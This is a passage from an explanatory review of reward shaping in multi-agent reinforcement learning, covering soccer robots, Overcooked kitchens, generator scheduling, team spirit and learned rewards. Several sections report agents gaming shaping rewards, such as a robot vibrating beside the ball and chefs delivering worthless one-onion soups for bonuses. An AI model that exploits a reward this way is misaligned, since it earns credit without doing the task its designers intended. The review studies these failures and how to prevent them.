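Middle was still useful in the larger version. Mannion and colleagues compared the groups by hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible outcomes a group's solutions match or beat. The maximum was 3.35. Middle averaged 2.85, against 2.16 for the team reward alone and 1.97 for Spread. They suggest that Middle works early in training because random exploration keeps a few agents in the other sections, where they are needed. As exploration fades, fewer agents leave the crowded section.

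Their second task was to schedule ten electricity generators over 24 hours while keeping fuel costs and emissions low. Nine agents each controlled one generator, and the tenth generator automatically made up any shortfall. One heuristic encouraged all nine agents to run their generators at high power, and another encouraged low power. A mixed heuristic assigned low power to four and high power to five, based on the plausible idea that some generators should meet the constant demand and others the peaks.

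| Reward | Cost (millions of dollars) | Emissions (hundreds of thousands of pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 2.66 | 3.33 |
| Team reward + high power | 2.72 | 3.68 |
| Team reward + mixed | 2.77 | 3.75 |
| Team reward | 2.76 | 3.91 |
| Team reward + low power | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Local reward | 4.11 | 28.83 |

The low-power advice sped up learning at first but gave a worse final result than no advice. It sounds reasonable for each generator, since running at lower power burns less fuel, but the tenth generator has to supply whatever demand the others don't meet. Mannion and colleagues had foreseen this risk, though they still expected the heuristic to speed up learning. The mixed heuristic divided the roles plausibly and reduced emissions, but it made no significant difference to cost.

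Difference rewards beat every hand-written potential in both tasks, but the designer must know the exact formula for the team's performance, have access to every agent's state and action, and choose a default action to represent an agent's absence. In the generator task, the default was to leave the power output unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists among the open problems estimating at scale how the team's performance would differ without a given agent, and shaping rewards for teams whose membership changes. A hand-written potential requires none of this. Each agent needs only its potential and the team reward, so the method can be used even when nobody can write down how the team's performance depends on each agent.

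## What do bonuses for intermediate steps teach a team to do?

Ng and colleagues describe two researchers who rewarded a robot soccer player for touching the ball, since good teams keep possession. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as it could. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), this kind of failure happens because many small rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

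The bonus does not have to be large. If an agent can collect a bonus b every k steps for as long as it likes, the bonuses are worth

b + γᵏb + γ²ᵏb + … = b / (1 − γᵏ).

With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of b per touch, touching the ball every second step gives a discounted total of about 50b. If b is 0.02, those touches are worth about as much as a 1-point goal scored immediately, and more than a goal that takes a while to score. A potential-based reward would have subtracted reward each time the robot lost contact with the ball. An event bonus subtracts nothing, so it allows reward exploitation, which means collecting shaping reward in ways that do not advance the task.

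### Why event bonuses are so common

Designers still use these bonuses. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on direct shaping rewards that carry no guarantee. Event bonuses are easy to write because a simulator usually records events such as passes and pickups, so the designer only has to assign each a value. A potential function must assign a value to every state, including those the designer didn't anticipate. Some advice is also hard to express as a potential because it concerns what an agent does rather than the state it reaches.

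Many papers mention their bonuses only in passing. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025), agents must spread out over a set of landmarks. They earn 0.5 for each landmark covered and a further bonus for getting close to one. For fairness, every algorithm in the comparison received the same bonuses, but experiments by Booth and colleagues suggest that a reward that suits one algorithm may not suit another.

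Bonuses affect a team's habits so reliably that some researchers use them to produce varied behavior. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses random bonuses to train agents with different styles in a soup-cooking game. Each agent had its own randomly drawn bonus for each of six events, such as picking up a plate or dropping an item on a counter. Rare events had larger bonuses so that frequent events would not dominate. The random bonuses stayed constant throughout training, while the ordinary shaping rewards faded.

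### Limiting what a bonus can earn

Designers of soccer tasks have found several ways to stop players from collecting the same bonus indefinitely, such as awarding it only once. In *GridToPix* (2021), three attackers play against a defender and a goalkeeper, and the field between the attackers and the goal is divided into three regions. The team earns 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each region, so these bonuses total at most 0.3, compared with 1 for a goal.

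Another way to stop a team from collecting the same bonus repeatedly is to penalize it for undoing the step. The agents in *Diversity is Strength* (2023) gain 0.2 for winning possession and lose 0.2 for losing it, so giving the ball away and winning it back earns nothing. The designers also gave one agent a tiny bonus of 0.0003 for holding the ball, specifically to teach it a more cautious style.

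*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the closest case to that of the vibrating robot. Early in training, before the team had opponents, its designers added a small reward to draw the nearest player towards the ball. They switched the reward off when the player was within a minimum radius of the ball, and whenever the ball was moving, to avoid penalising players for moving it. The radius also means that a player gets no reward for hovering next to the ball.

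Andre and Teller, who had told Ng and colleagues about the vibrating robot, ranked their rewards in strict order of importance. In *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), they bred teams of eleven soccer programs by artificial evolution, which keeps and recombines the programs that score best. A team earned thousandths of a point for getting near the ball, hundredths for kicking it, whole points for each goal and tens of points for winning. Each reward outweighed all the less important ones together, so once a team could score goals, its approach to the ball hardly affected its total. The evolved team finished mid-table at the 1998 RoboCup, with a win, a draw and a loss.

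This ordering suits evolution, which depends only on which of two teams scored higher, so a thousandth of a point is enough to decide between two teams that never kick the ball. In reinforcement learning, the size of an update usually depends on the size of the reward, so a bonus that small may be lost in the noise from larger rewards.

### Who should get the bonus?

All these methods limit how much agents can earn from a bonus, but with a team the designer also has to decide which agents receive it. This is especially hard in keepaway soccer, which has no goals to score and so no obvious moment for a reward. If the takers intercept a pass, the keeper who passed may be at fault, or a teammate who failed to get free.

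In *Experimental Analysis of Reward Design for Continuing Task in Multiagent Domains*, Arai and Tanaka (2006) found that the choice of reward strongly affected how keepers behaved, and that their own reward function produced better play than the conventional one. In *Effects of Shaping a Reward on Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Arai warns that raising each keeper's own reward does not always make the team keep the ball longer. According to Arai, individual rewards can produce better or worse cooperation than a shared reward, depending on how good they are.

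### An experiment in a divided kitchen

Urgun and Gungor measured how much this choice can matter. Their main test used Forced Coordination, the Overcooked layout in which a supplier passes onions and dishes over a counter to a cook. A valid soup has three onions and earns the 20-point task reward. The chefs can start cooking with fewer, but that soup earns no task reward. Both chefs learn with Urgun and Gungor's version of MAPPO, which keeps the two chefs' rewards separate.

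They compared five conditions.

| Condition | Source of the shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Task only | None |
| Manual | A person: in Overcooked, the native bonuses, shared between the two chefs |
| Eureka pattern | A language model, which writes several reward programs and revises them after seeing the training results |
| Agent without measurements | A language-model agent that can also run short training trials before it revises a program |
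| Agent with measurements | The same agent, which also receives measurements of what each program encourages |

The three searches had the same maximum budget. The Eureka pattern trained six candidate programs for a full run each. The agents trained four for full runs, but could use the equivalent of two more on quarter-length trials. Urgun and Gungor selected programs by task reward alone. They then froze each selected program and trained five new teams with it, using random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's chance events) not used in the search. Each team played 30 evaluation games.

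Urgun and Gungor also trained teams in Forced Coordination with the native bonuses in their usual form, where only the chef who performs an action gets the points.

### 407 invalid soups

Teams trained on the task reward alone scored 0.0. Teams trained with native shaping were much busier but hardly more successful. In 150 evaluation games, they delivered 407 invalid soups and no valid ones, and 386 of the soups contained only one onion.

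Urgun and Gungor trace this to the 5-point bonus for picking up a cooked soup, which a chef gets even if the soup is worthless. Native shaping also does nothing to discourage a chef from cooking an incomplete recipe. A chef therefore earns 11 points of shaping reward for a one-onion soup: 3 for the onion, 3 for the dish and 5 for the soup.

To work out what the chefs could have earned instead, suppose the supplier passes three onions, which the cook can make into three bad soups or one good one. The supplier gets the dish bonus, because the dishes are on its side of the counter, and each chef gets half of the task reward.

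| | Three one-onion soups | One three-onion soup |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 9 for onions + 15 for soups = 24 | 9 for onions + 5 for soup + 10 for delivery = 24 |
| Supplier | 9 for dishes | 3 for dish + 10 for delivery = 13 |
| Team | 33 | 37 |

The good soup earns the team more and takes less cooking and carrying, but the cook gets 24 points either way. The cook is also likely to discover the bad soup first, because it needs only one onion from the supplier and earns bonuses at almost every stage. The 10 points for a delivery require two more onions in the pot, and a cook that has never made a valid delivery has no experience to suggest that they are worth waiting for.

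### Sharing the same points

The bonus for worthless soup cannot fully explain why native shaping failed, because the manual reward includes it too. The two rewards have the same terms and give the team the same total. The only difference is that the manual reward shares the points between the chefs, which was enough to turn failure into moderate success.

| Shaping reward | Return when the chefs share the credit | Return when only the acting chef gets it |
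|---|---|---|
| Native bonuses | 65.6 | 0.4 |
| Program selected by the agent with measurements | About 68 | 0.4 |

A return of 65.6 means a little over three valid soups per game, while a return of 0.4 means one every 50 games.

The second row repeats the test with a different reward. In the selected program, when the cook puts a useful onion in the pot, the cook gets 4.5 points and the supplier gets 1.5. Urgun and Gungor gave all 6 to the cook instead and left the other terms unchanged. The return fell in all five runs, by 67.7 points on average, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per game. To check that nothing else had changed, they recalculated the rewards for all 120,000 steps of the evaluation games and confirmed that the team totals matched.

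The supplier stops supplying because passing an onion no longer affects its own reward early in training. When it puts an onion on the counter and the cook drops it into the pot, only the cook gets the points. The supplier is rewarded for its onions only after a valid delivery, which requires three onions in one pot and a cook that has learned what to do with them. With shared credit, the supplier gets some points as soon as the cook uses an onion, so the algorithm can reinforce passing.

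The two chefs' interests do not conflict, since both would earn more if the team made valid soups. But the supplier cannot learn this while the cook is still a beginner, and the cook needs onions to improve.

The result does not carry over to QMIX, VDN or any other learner that optimises a single team reward.

### Repairing the reward step by step

The agent with measurements started from native shaping and found the need for shared credit by itself. Its measurements, taken in fixed test situations, show how much more or less an agent would earn from an action than from standing still, and which agents receive credit when the team makes progress. Urgun and Gungor call the first measurement the "gap". A positive gap for picking up an invalid soup means that the reward encourages the mistake.

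The table follows the search over two rounds. Each row reports a single training run.

| Reward program | Gap for starting an invalid soup | Gap for picking one up | Return | Invalid soups per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native shaping | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Round 1: penalise invalid soups | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Round 1: also share credit for useful ingredients | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
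| Round 2: make the pickup gap negative | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Round 2: also credit the supplier for valid soups | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

Penalising invalid soups stopped the chefs from making them, but the chefs then delivered nothing. The team had learned only one way to earn reward, and the penalty removed it without giving the supplier a new reason to pass onions.

The big improvement came when agents shared credit for useful ingredient placements. The same program also added a small penalty for picking up a dish too early, so the improvement could have come from either change. The test with the 6-point placements shows that sharing was responsible, because it changed only who got the credit.

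Making the pickup gap slightly negative had little effect. The last program in the table, which was selected because it had the highest return, also rewards the supplier when the cook collects a valid soup. It still gives 5 points for picking up a valid soup, as native shaping does, but only if the soup is worth something.

### How much better was the repaired reward?

The table gives final results on new seeds, with the standard deviation over the five teams in each condition. Asymmetric Advantages is an Overcooked kitchen where either chef can make soup alone. The maximum foraging score is 1.

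| Condition | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Level-Based Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.704 ± 0.316 |
| Manual | 65.6 ± 32.7 | 194.8 ± 113.0 | 0.664 ± 0.215 |
| Eureka pattern | 65.1 ± 15.4 | 345.3 ± 25.8 | 0.742 ± 0.330 |
| Agent without measurements | 37.3 ± 36.2 | 372.1 ± 33.2 | 0.747 ± 0.212 |
| Agent with measurements | 87.2 ± 27.4 | 380.4 ± 37.6 | 0.882 ± 0.069 |

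The two agents in Forced Coordination provide the cleanest test of whether the measurements help. Both used the same language model, tools and budget and started from native shaping, but the one with the measurements reached 87.2 and the other 37.3. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.9 to 93.9, so the measurements probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The Eureka pattern had an easier start because its search began from the manual reward, which already shared the credit, and it ended up scoring about the same as that reward.

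The evidence against the simple manual reward is weaker. The selected program scored 21.6 points higher, but the 95% interval runs from −8.8 to 50.3. The selected program also scored only about 68 on the seeds used to test who gets the credit, close to the manual reward's 65.6 on its own seeds. Using a different set of five runs can evidently shift the average by about 20 points.

Teams with the selected program delivered 0.17 invalid soups per game, compared with 1.20 for teams with the manual reward, which was more than a quarter of their deliveries. Sharing the credit had got the supplier to work but left the bonus for worthless soup in place, and the chefs kept earning it.

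Urgun and Gungor then doubled the training time in Forced Coordination. The selected program still had the highest return, 168.0, but the Eureka pattern was close at 163.1. The agent without measurements averaged 101.9 because two of its five teams earned almost nothing. None of the selected program's leads was now clearly different from zero. It mainly helped teams learn faster. Its return averaged 88.5 over all of training, compared with 73.3 for the manual reward and 75.9 for the Eureka pattern.

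In Asymmetric Advantages, the measurements added little. The agent without them worked out on its own that it should reward valid cooking starts and penalise invalid ones. A chef there does not depend on a supplier, so allocating credit correctly probably helps less.

Each condition had only one search, so a second search by either agent might have found a better or worse program. All the teams had two members, and all the searches used the same language model. Urgun and Gungor also had to design separate measurements for each task, so some of the designer's knowledge went into the measurements instead of the reward.

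### A bonus for walking to the wrong food

The foraging task, in which two agents have to load each item together, shows a different kind of mistake. The manual reward gave agents credit for getting closer to food, which made them learn faster. Their average score over all of training was nearly twice that of teams with only the task reward.

The teams with the manual reward did not finish any better, however. They ended at 0.664 and collected all the food in 43.3% of games, compared with 0.704 and 46.0% for teams with the task reward alone. These differences are well within the variation between runs, so the bonus had no clear effect on the final result.

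A likely reason is that the manual reward credited each agent for approaching the food nearest to itself, even if that took the team away from an item the two could load together. Such moves earned 0.056 on average, while progress towards a common target earned 0.031. If each agent has a different item close by, both can collect their bonuses and end up waiting beside food they can't load alone.

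The repaired program subtracted 0.010 from the reward for moves away from the common target and raised the reward for progress towards it to 0.086. Teams trained with it collected all the food in 75.3% of games, and their results varied much less from run to run. Teams trained with the best programs from the other two searches did so in 60.0% and 52.7% of games, and neither program had passed a check on a second development seed.

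## How does sharing reward affect roles and work with new partners?

Two teams of robots can earn the same score while dividing the work differently. Each robot might do the whole job alone or specialise in one part of it. The reward function influences which division a team learns and how well an agent works with new partners.

### Foraging robots

Balch studied both roles and performance in teams of up to eight simulated robots. The robots had ten minutes to collect red and blue objects from a field and deliver each one to the bin of its colour. Each robot used Q-learning to choose among six ready-made behaviours, such as wandering, approaching a red object or carrying one to its bin.

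Balch compared three rewards. The local reward went only to the robot that made a delivery, while the team reward went to every robot whenever any of them made one. The shaped reward, adapted from Matarić's, also gave a robot credit for picking up an object and for carrying it towards the bin.

To measure diversity, Balch borrowed entropy from information theory. If pᵢ is the share of the team's robots that belong to behaviour group i, then

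H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A simple diversity score is 0 for four identical robots, 0.81 for three alike and one different, 1 for two matching pairs, and 2 for four different robots. It counts two robots as different even if they disagree only in some rare situation. *Hierarchic Social Entropy* (Balch, 2000) therefore measures how often two robots would choose different behaviours, giving more weight to the situations they encounter most often. The refined score groups the robots at every level of similarity, from nearly identical to loosely alike, and combines the results.

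| Reward | Deliveries | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Local | As many as the best hand-written strategy | Middle |
| Shaped | As many as the best hand-written strategy | Lowest for all but one team size |
| Team | Fewest | Highest |

More diverse teams delivered less, with a rank correlation of −0.96. According to Balch, a robot rewarded for its own deliveries learns which action works in each situation, and the same actions work for its teammates, so they all end up behaving alike. Shaping guides them even more uniformly. Under the team reward, a delivery also reinforces whatever the other robots were doing at the time.

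The correlation does not show that diversity caused the low scores. Each robot started with random Q-values, which made the teams as diverse as possible before training, and a noisy team reward may have removed less of that initial diversity. Poor credit assignment could then explain both the diversity and the low scores. Diversity is also not always bad for foraging. Kaminka and Douchan found that it was important in their swarms, where the difference reward made robots account for the delays they caused each other.

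### Soccer robots

Balch's *Learning Roles* had found the opposite in soccer. Four robots played against a fixed team of three forwards and a goalkeeper. Each learned to choose between going to the ball, getting behind it and dropping back, based only on whether it was already behind the ball. The team reward gave every robot +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded. The local reward gave those points only to the robot nearest the ball.

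All ten teams with the local reward ended up with four identical forwards, and they lost by an average of 4 goals to 6. All ten teams with the team reward developed roles: one forward, one or two goalkeepers, and one or two players that always tried to get behind the ball. They won by an average of 6 to 4. These robots all started with Q-values of zero, so their differences must have come from training.

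The local reward gave no robot a reason to defend. A goalkeeper is often nearest the ball when the other team scores, and never when its own team does, so it receives penalties but no rewards. Balch was not certain why soccer and foraging gave opposite results, but suggested that diversity helps a team more when the task needs several robots, unlike foraging, which one robot can do well alone.

### When do specialists earn more?

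*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) gives a more exact condition. In its model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner rule combines the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and an outer rule combines the task scores into the team reward. The "heterogeneity gain" is the extra reward a team can earn when its agents may each divide their effort differently, compared with when they must all divide it the same way.

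Take two robots and two tasks. The table shows the team reward under four pairs of rules.

| Score for each task | Team reward | Both robots split their effort evenly | Each robot takes one task | Both robots take the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher of the two efforts | Average of the task scores | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average effort | Average of the task scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower of the two efforts | Average of the task scores | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
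| Higher of the two efforts | Higher task score | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first reward requires the robots to specialize. It suits a job such as searching two rooms, where a second searcher in the same room adds nothing. The third suits lifting, where one robot alone achieves nothing. Under the fourth, two robots do well whether they specialize or both pick the same task.

The general condition depends on how a rule's value changes when a fixed amount of effort is spread more unevenly. The rule is Schur-convex if its value rises and Schur-concave if it falls. The maximum is Schur-convex because efforts of 1 and 0 give 1, while two efforts of 0.5 give 0.5. The minimum is Schur-concave because it gives 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

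Amir and colleagues proved that specialists can earn more than identical agents if the inner rule is strictly Schur-convex and a higher score on any task always raises the team reward. The exception is when the best plan for identical agents puts them all on a single task. If the inner rule is Schur-concave, specialists never have an advantage. A strictly Schur-convex outer rule has the opposite effect, removing the gain if the task scores always add up to the same total.

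This may explain Balch's results, though neither task fits the model exactly. The foraging score is the sum of the robots' deliveries, which gives specialists no particular advantage. In soccer, one good goalkeeper is probably worth more than four robots that each defend a quarter of the time.

Whether specialized roles earn more shared reward also depends on whether agents can split their effort. Suppose two robots have two tasks, each task's score is the average effort they put into it, and the team reward is the lower score. Robots that split their effort evenly earn 0.5, the same as two specialists. If each robot has to choose one task, identical robots both choose the same one and earn 0, while specialists still earn 0.5.

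Amir and colleagues tested the theory by training teams with nine rewards, each pairing an inner and an outer rule chosen from minimum, mean and maximum. They compared agents that each had their own neural network with agents that shared one. In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, the gains from separate networks matched the theory exactly. The theory also predicted which rewards would favour separate networks in two longer tasks, one where agents navigated to several goals and another where two chasers caught two runaways. In the navigation task, separate networks helped only when the inner rule was the maximum and the outer rule was the minimum or the mean.

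They then had a program adjust the reward's parameters to maximize the gain. It started from plain averages and found the combination the theory recommends, a Schur-convex inner rule and a Schur-concave outer rule.

Agents that share a network can still behave differently. When Amir and colleagues let agents with a shared network sense each other, the agents could take different roles, and separate networks lost their advantage. Zarov and colleagues report that their language-model agents learned roles and a hierarchy from one collective reward, even though every agent was a copy of the same model.

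### Team spirit

Amir and colleagues' theory identifies the best division of labour under a team reward, but a team still has to find it, and a reward that every agent shares can make that hard. OpenAI Five used a compromise called "team spirit", a number τ between 0 and 1. If ρᵢ is the reward that hero i earns from the project's list of weighted outcomes, and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, then hero i learns from

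rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and its teammates earn nothing.

| Team spirit | Hero who earned the point | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The five rewards add up to 1 in every row, so team spirit changes only who gets the credit.

Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted the heroes to play for the team, so their target was a τ of 1. But early in training, sharing adds noise from four teammates who are also beginners. With less sharing, a hero gets clearer feedback while it learns basic fighting skills. Berner and colleagues therefore raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during the project.

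Berner and colleagues tested the idea in smaller training runs with different values of τ. No sharing worked best at the start, up to a skill rating of about 125. Values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest. They expected full sharing to win later on, but these runs stopped well below 254, the rating of the agent that beat the champions.

A second full-scale training run gives some reason to doubt that full sharing was necessary. Berner and colleagues started τ at 0.3 again and began raising it to 0.8 after 13 days. They had planned to raise it to 1 later, but the new agent matched the original's skill before they did.

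### Can a team share too much?

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, found a case in which full sharing gave a worse result even at the end of training. An agent's "credo" is a set of three weights that add up to 1:

reward = ψ × own reward + φ × average in its group + ω × average over all agents.

The main test was Cleanup, a game in which agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. With purely local rewards, each agent prefers to leave the cleaning to others. If all agents receive the average reward, the game becomes fully cooperative.

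Radke and colleagues trained six agents, in three pairs, with 21 different credos and eight runs of each. The table shows four of these credos, with roles taken from one typical run of each.

| Own reward | Pair's average | Everyone's average | Mean reward per agent | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 | Four cleaners, two pickers |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 | Two cleaners, four pickers |
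| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 | Two cleaners, four pickers |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 | Fewer than two full-time cleaners |

Purely local rewards did worst of the 21 reward schemes, but letting each agent keep a fifth of its own reward raised the result by 33% compared with full sharing. Under full sharing, a cleaner receives a sixth of the value of every apple without picking any, so it has little reason to try picking. The shared reward would have risen if two of the four cleaners had moved to the orchard, but they never learned to do so. A small personal reward for picking apples was enough to get them to move.

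Radke and colleagues suspect that credit assignment gets harder as more agents share a reward. This would also explain why sharing within pairs worked so well, since an agent in a pair can more easily tell what its own actions achieved. Full sharing worked as intended in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the best joint policy is for everyone to cooperate and nobody needs a special role.

*SocialJax* (2025) compared several degrees of sharing across a wider set of games. In its version of Cleanup, a sharing ratio of 0.5 beat full sharing. In Gift Refinement, only full sharing worked well, probably because agents in that game have an especially strong incentive to let others do the work. Too little sharing can hurt even when agents' interests align. In Urgun and Gungor's kitchen, the supplier agent stopped supplying when it got no share of the credit.

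Designers can also limit which agents share rewards. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) compared four reward functions for agents that travel to goals and arrive at different times. The agents reached their goals most often and collided least when each earned its goal reward only once and shared rewards only with agents that were still active.

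### Partners from other teams

Agents that train together get used to each other's habits. A cook in Forced Coordination might learn to expect onions at one end of the counter, then stand idle when a new partner leaves them at the other. Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner without further training.

A common approach is to train an agent with many different partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* lists several ways to produce them, including saving copies of agents at early, middle and late stages of training so that their skill varies. Reward design can also make partners differ. Random bonuses give them different preferences, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) penalises them in certain states to steer them towards different ways of coordinating.

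Most of these methods assume that future partners learned from the same reward. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) point out in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* that this is unrealistic. For example, two companies' self-driving cars both have to reach their destinations, but one company may put more weight on speed and the other on safety.

The researchers tested a remedy in three Overcooked kitchens. Their shaping reward has six weights between 0 and 10. Three are for events (putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up a soup) and three are for being close to the dish dispenser, a pot or a soup. They chose ten sets of weights and used an existing method, TrajeDi, to train a separate population of agents with each. TrajeDi encourages agents in a population to behave differently and trains one extra agent to cooperate with all of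 them. The ten extra agents formed an ensemble that voted on every move.

Powell and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the ten sets:

- **Random** draws every weight independently.
- **Stratified grid** divides each weight's range into ten equal slices and uses each slice once.
- **Surrogate network** learns from 41 earlier training results to predict the task reward, then picks the best of 1,000 random sets.
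- **Language model** sees the same 41 results and proposes ten sets that should be both varied and effective.

The test partners were ordinary MAPPO agents, each trained with random weights that the ensemble's designers had not used. The table gives the average task reward.

| Agent | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One TrajeDi agent, standard shaping | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
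| Ensemble, standard shaping for all ten | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ensemble, random | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ensemble, language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ensemble, stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ensemble, surrogate network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

Much of the improvement came from voting. In Random3, a kitchen where both chefs can reach everything, ten voting agents with the same standard shaping scored more than three times as much as one agent. Varying the shaping raised the ensemble's score further in every kitchen, by 27% to 51% with random weights and by 62% to 119% with the stratified grid and surrogate network.

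Variety cannot be the whole explanation, because the surrogate network's choices were the least varied, covering an average of 63% of the available range compared with 97% for the stratified grid. The network gave all three event bonuses average weights above 9 out of 10, apparently because strong shaping had produced the best scores in the earlier results. Its ensemble may have done well mainly because its members were better at the cooking task. Random weights varied more but sometimes produced near-duplicates, and three of the ten sets in Random3 produced very poor agents.

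Powell and colleagues did not test an ensemble whose ten members all used the single best set of weights, which would have helped separate the benefit of variety from that of stronger shaping. They also tested only Overcooked, and all the unfamiliar partners learned with the same algorithm. A person, or a partner trained with a different algorithm, might have habits that none of the ten agents had met.

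## Can shaping be faded out or learned instead of fixed by hand?

A designer who doubts a set of shaping weights can reduce them during training or have a program learn the shaping reward. The simpler option is fading. At training step k, each agent learns from

r + wₖF,

where r is the task reward, F is the shaping reward and the weight wₖ falls from 1 to 0. Carroll and colleagues treated their Overcooked bonuses this way.

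### What fading fixes

Once the weight reaches zero, an agent gains nothing by collecting shaping reward for its own sake. In Forced Coordination, three worthless one-onion soups earned the cook 24 points, the same as one valid soup. With the bonuses weighted by w, the three bad soups earn the cook 24w and the valid soup earns 14w + 10, because the cook's 10-point half of the delivery reward does not shrink. At w = 0.5, the bad soups earn 12 points and the valid soup earns 17.

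The cook still has to discover this. If it has never taken part in a valid delivery, its usual soups earn less and less until nothing it does earns any reward, leaving it in the same position as a chef trained on the task reward alone. Fading is therefore safest when the team already completes the task occasionally before the shaping weight gets small.

A team can also form a habit that the task reward keeps in place after the bonus fades. For example, the two robots earn 10 for lifting the heavy box together, 2 for the light one and 0 if they split up. Suppose the designer gives robot 1 a bonus of 11 for going to the light box. Robot 1 will go there whatever robot 2 does, and robot 2 will follow, because 2 is better than 0. When the bonus fades, neither robot gains by switching to the heavy box alone. Switching would be worthwhile if the partner went to the heavy box more than one time in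 six, but a partner that picks a box at random on 10% of its turns goes there on only 5%. The team therefore stays with the light box, which is an equilibrium of the task but a worse one than lifting the heavy box together. No published study seems to have measured how long such habits last after a bonus fades.

Potential-based shaping needs fading less, since it leaves the equilibria alone, and a careless fade can break its guarantee. Suppose a chef picks up a dish with a potential of 3 and the weight then drops from 1 to 0.5. The chef has gained 2.97 points and pays only 1.5 to put the dish back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Bahrpeyma, gives the correct form, which puts the weight inside the potential:

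γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s).

Picking up the dish now earns 1.485, and putting it back one step later brings a penalty of 1.5, which discounts to 1.485. Changing the weight only between episodes also works, because each episode then has one fixed potential.

### What triggers the change

Bahrpeyma sorts changing rewards by what makes them change.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| A timetable | Bonuses shrink steadily, or stop at a set step |
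| The agent's experience | A bonus for novelty shrinks as a state becomes familiar |
| Measured performance | A "teacher" program adjusts the weights as the learner improves |
| A stage of the task | The shaping changes when the agent moves on to a harder task |
| A person's feedback | A trainer praises improvement on what the agent could do before |

A timetable is easy to write, but it doesn't adjust to how the agents are doing. The teacher program in the third row, by Wang and colleagues, outperformed hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a real vehicle. Hu and colleagues had a program learn the shaping weights from their effect on the task reward, and the program could make use of helpful shaping rewards and filter out harmful ones. Learning the weights takes more computing, and differences between random seeds can make it hard to tell whether a change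 in the weights helped.

Methods that choose their shaping by measured performance also tend to lack a guarantee that the best policy is preserved. None of those Bahrpeyma counted preserved it exactly. The theory doesn't rule out a method that does both, so the gap may reflect which methods the review included.

Another option is to leave the reward unchanged and fade out the advice. Behboudian and colleagues let advice influence which action the agent picks, then reduced that influence to zero. Under their conditions, the agent converges to the best policy even if the advice is misleading.

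Most of this research is on single agents. For teams, Bahrpeyma warns that arbitrarily shaping individual agents' rewards can encourage free-riding or stabilise bad conventions, as the bonus for robot 1 did. Agents may also appear to learn faster only because the shaping has changed the game.

Some recent methods avoid the question by giving agents no extra reward for how they divide the work. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main language-model agent and the subagents it sends out in parallel to research parts of a question. It bases rewards on final outcomes and credits subagents according to what their reports contributed. It measures the time saved by working in parallel but does not reward it, so there is no weight to choose or fade. This probably works better for agents that can already answer some questions before training than for chefs that begin by moving at random.

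### Learning a reward from rankings

Fading starts from bonuses that somebody has written. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal have a neural network learn a dense reward from the sparse one. Even if a reward arrives too seldom to guide each action, it can show which of two attempts went better. Their method, adapted from an earlier one for single agents, repeats four steps:

1. The agents act and learn using the current version of the learned reward. The program stores 16-step segments of their joint trajectories, the records of what all the agents observed and did.
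2. The program draws 8,192 pairs of segments. For each agent, it ranks the two segments in a pair by how much of the original sparse reward that agent earned.
3. It adjusts the reward network so that the better segment receives the higher total.
4. The agents train on the updated reward, which produces new segments to rank.

For the third step, let R̂(A) and R̂(B) be the learned rewards that an agent collects over segments A and B, with later rewards discounted. The network's estimate of the probability that A is better is

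exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)).

If the totals are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, the estimated probability that A earned more of the sparse reward is 57%. The update then widens the gap between the totals if A did earn more, and narrows or reverses it if B did.

All agents share one reward network, which computes each agent's reward from that agent's own observation and action. The learned reward replaces the original reward during training, whereas shaping usually adds to it.

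### When a ranking is enough

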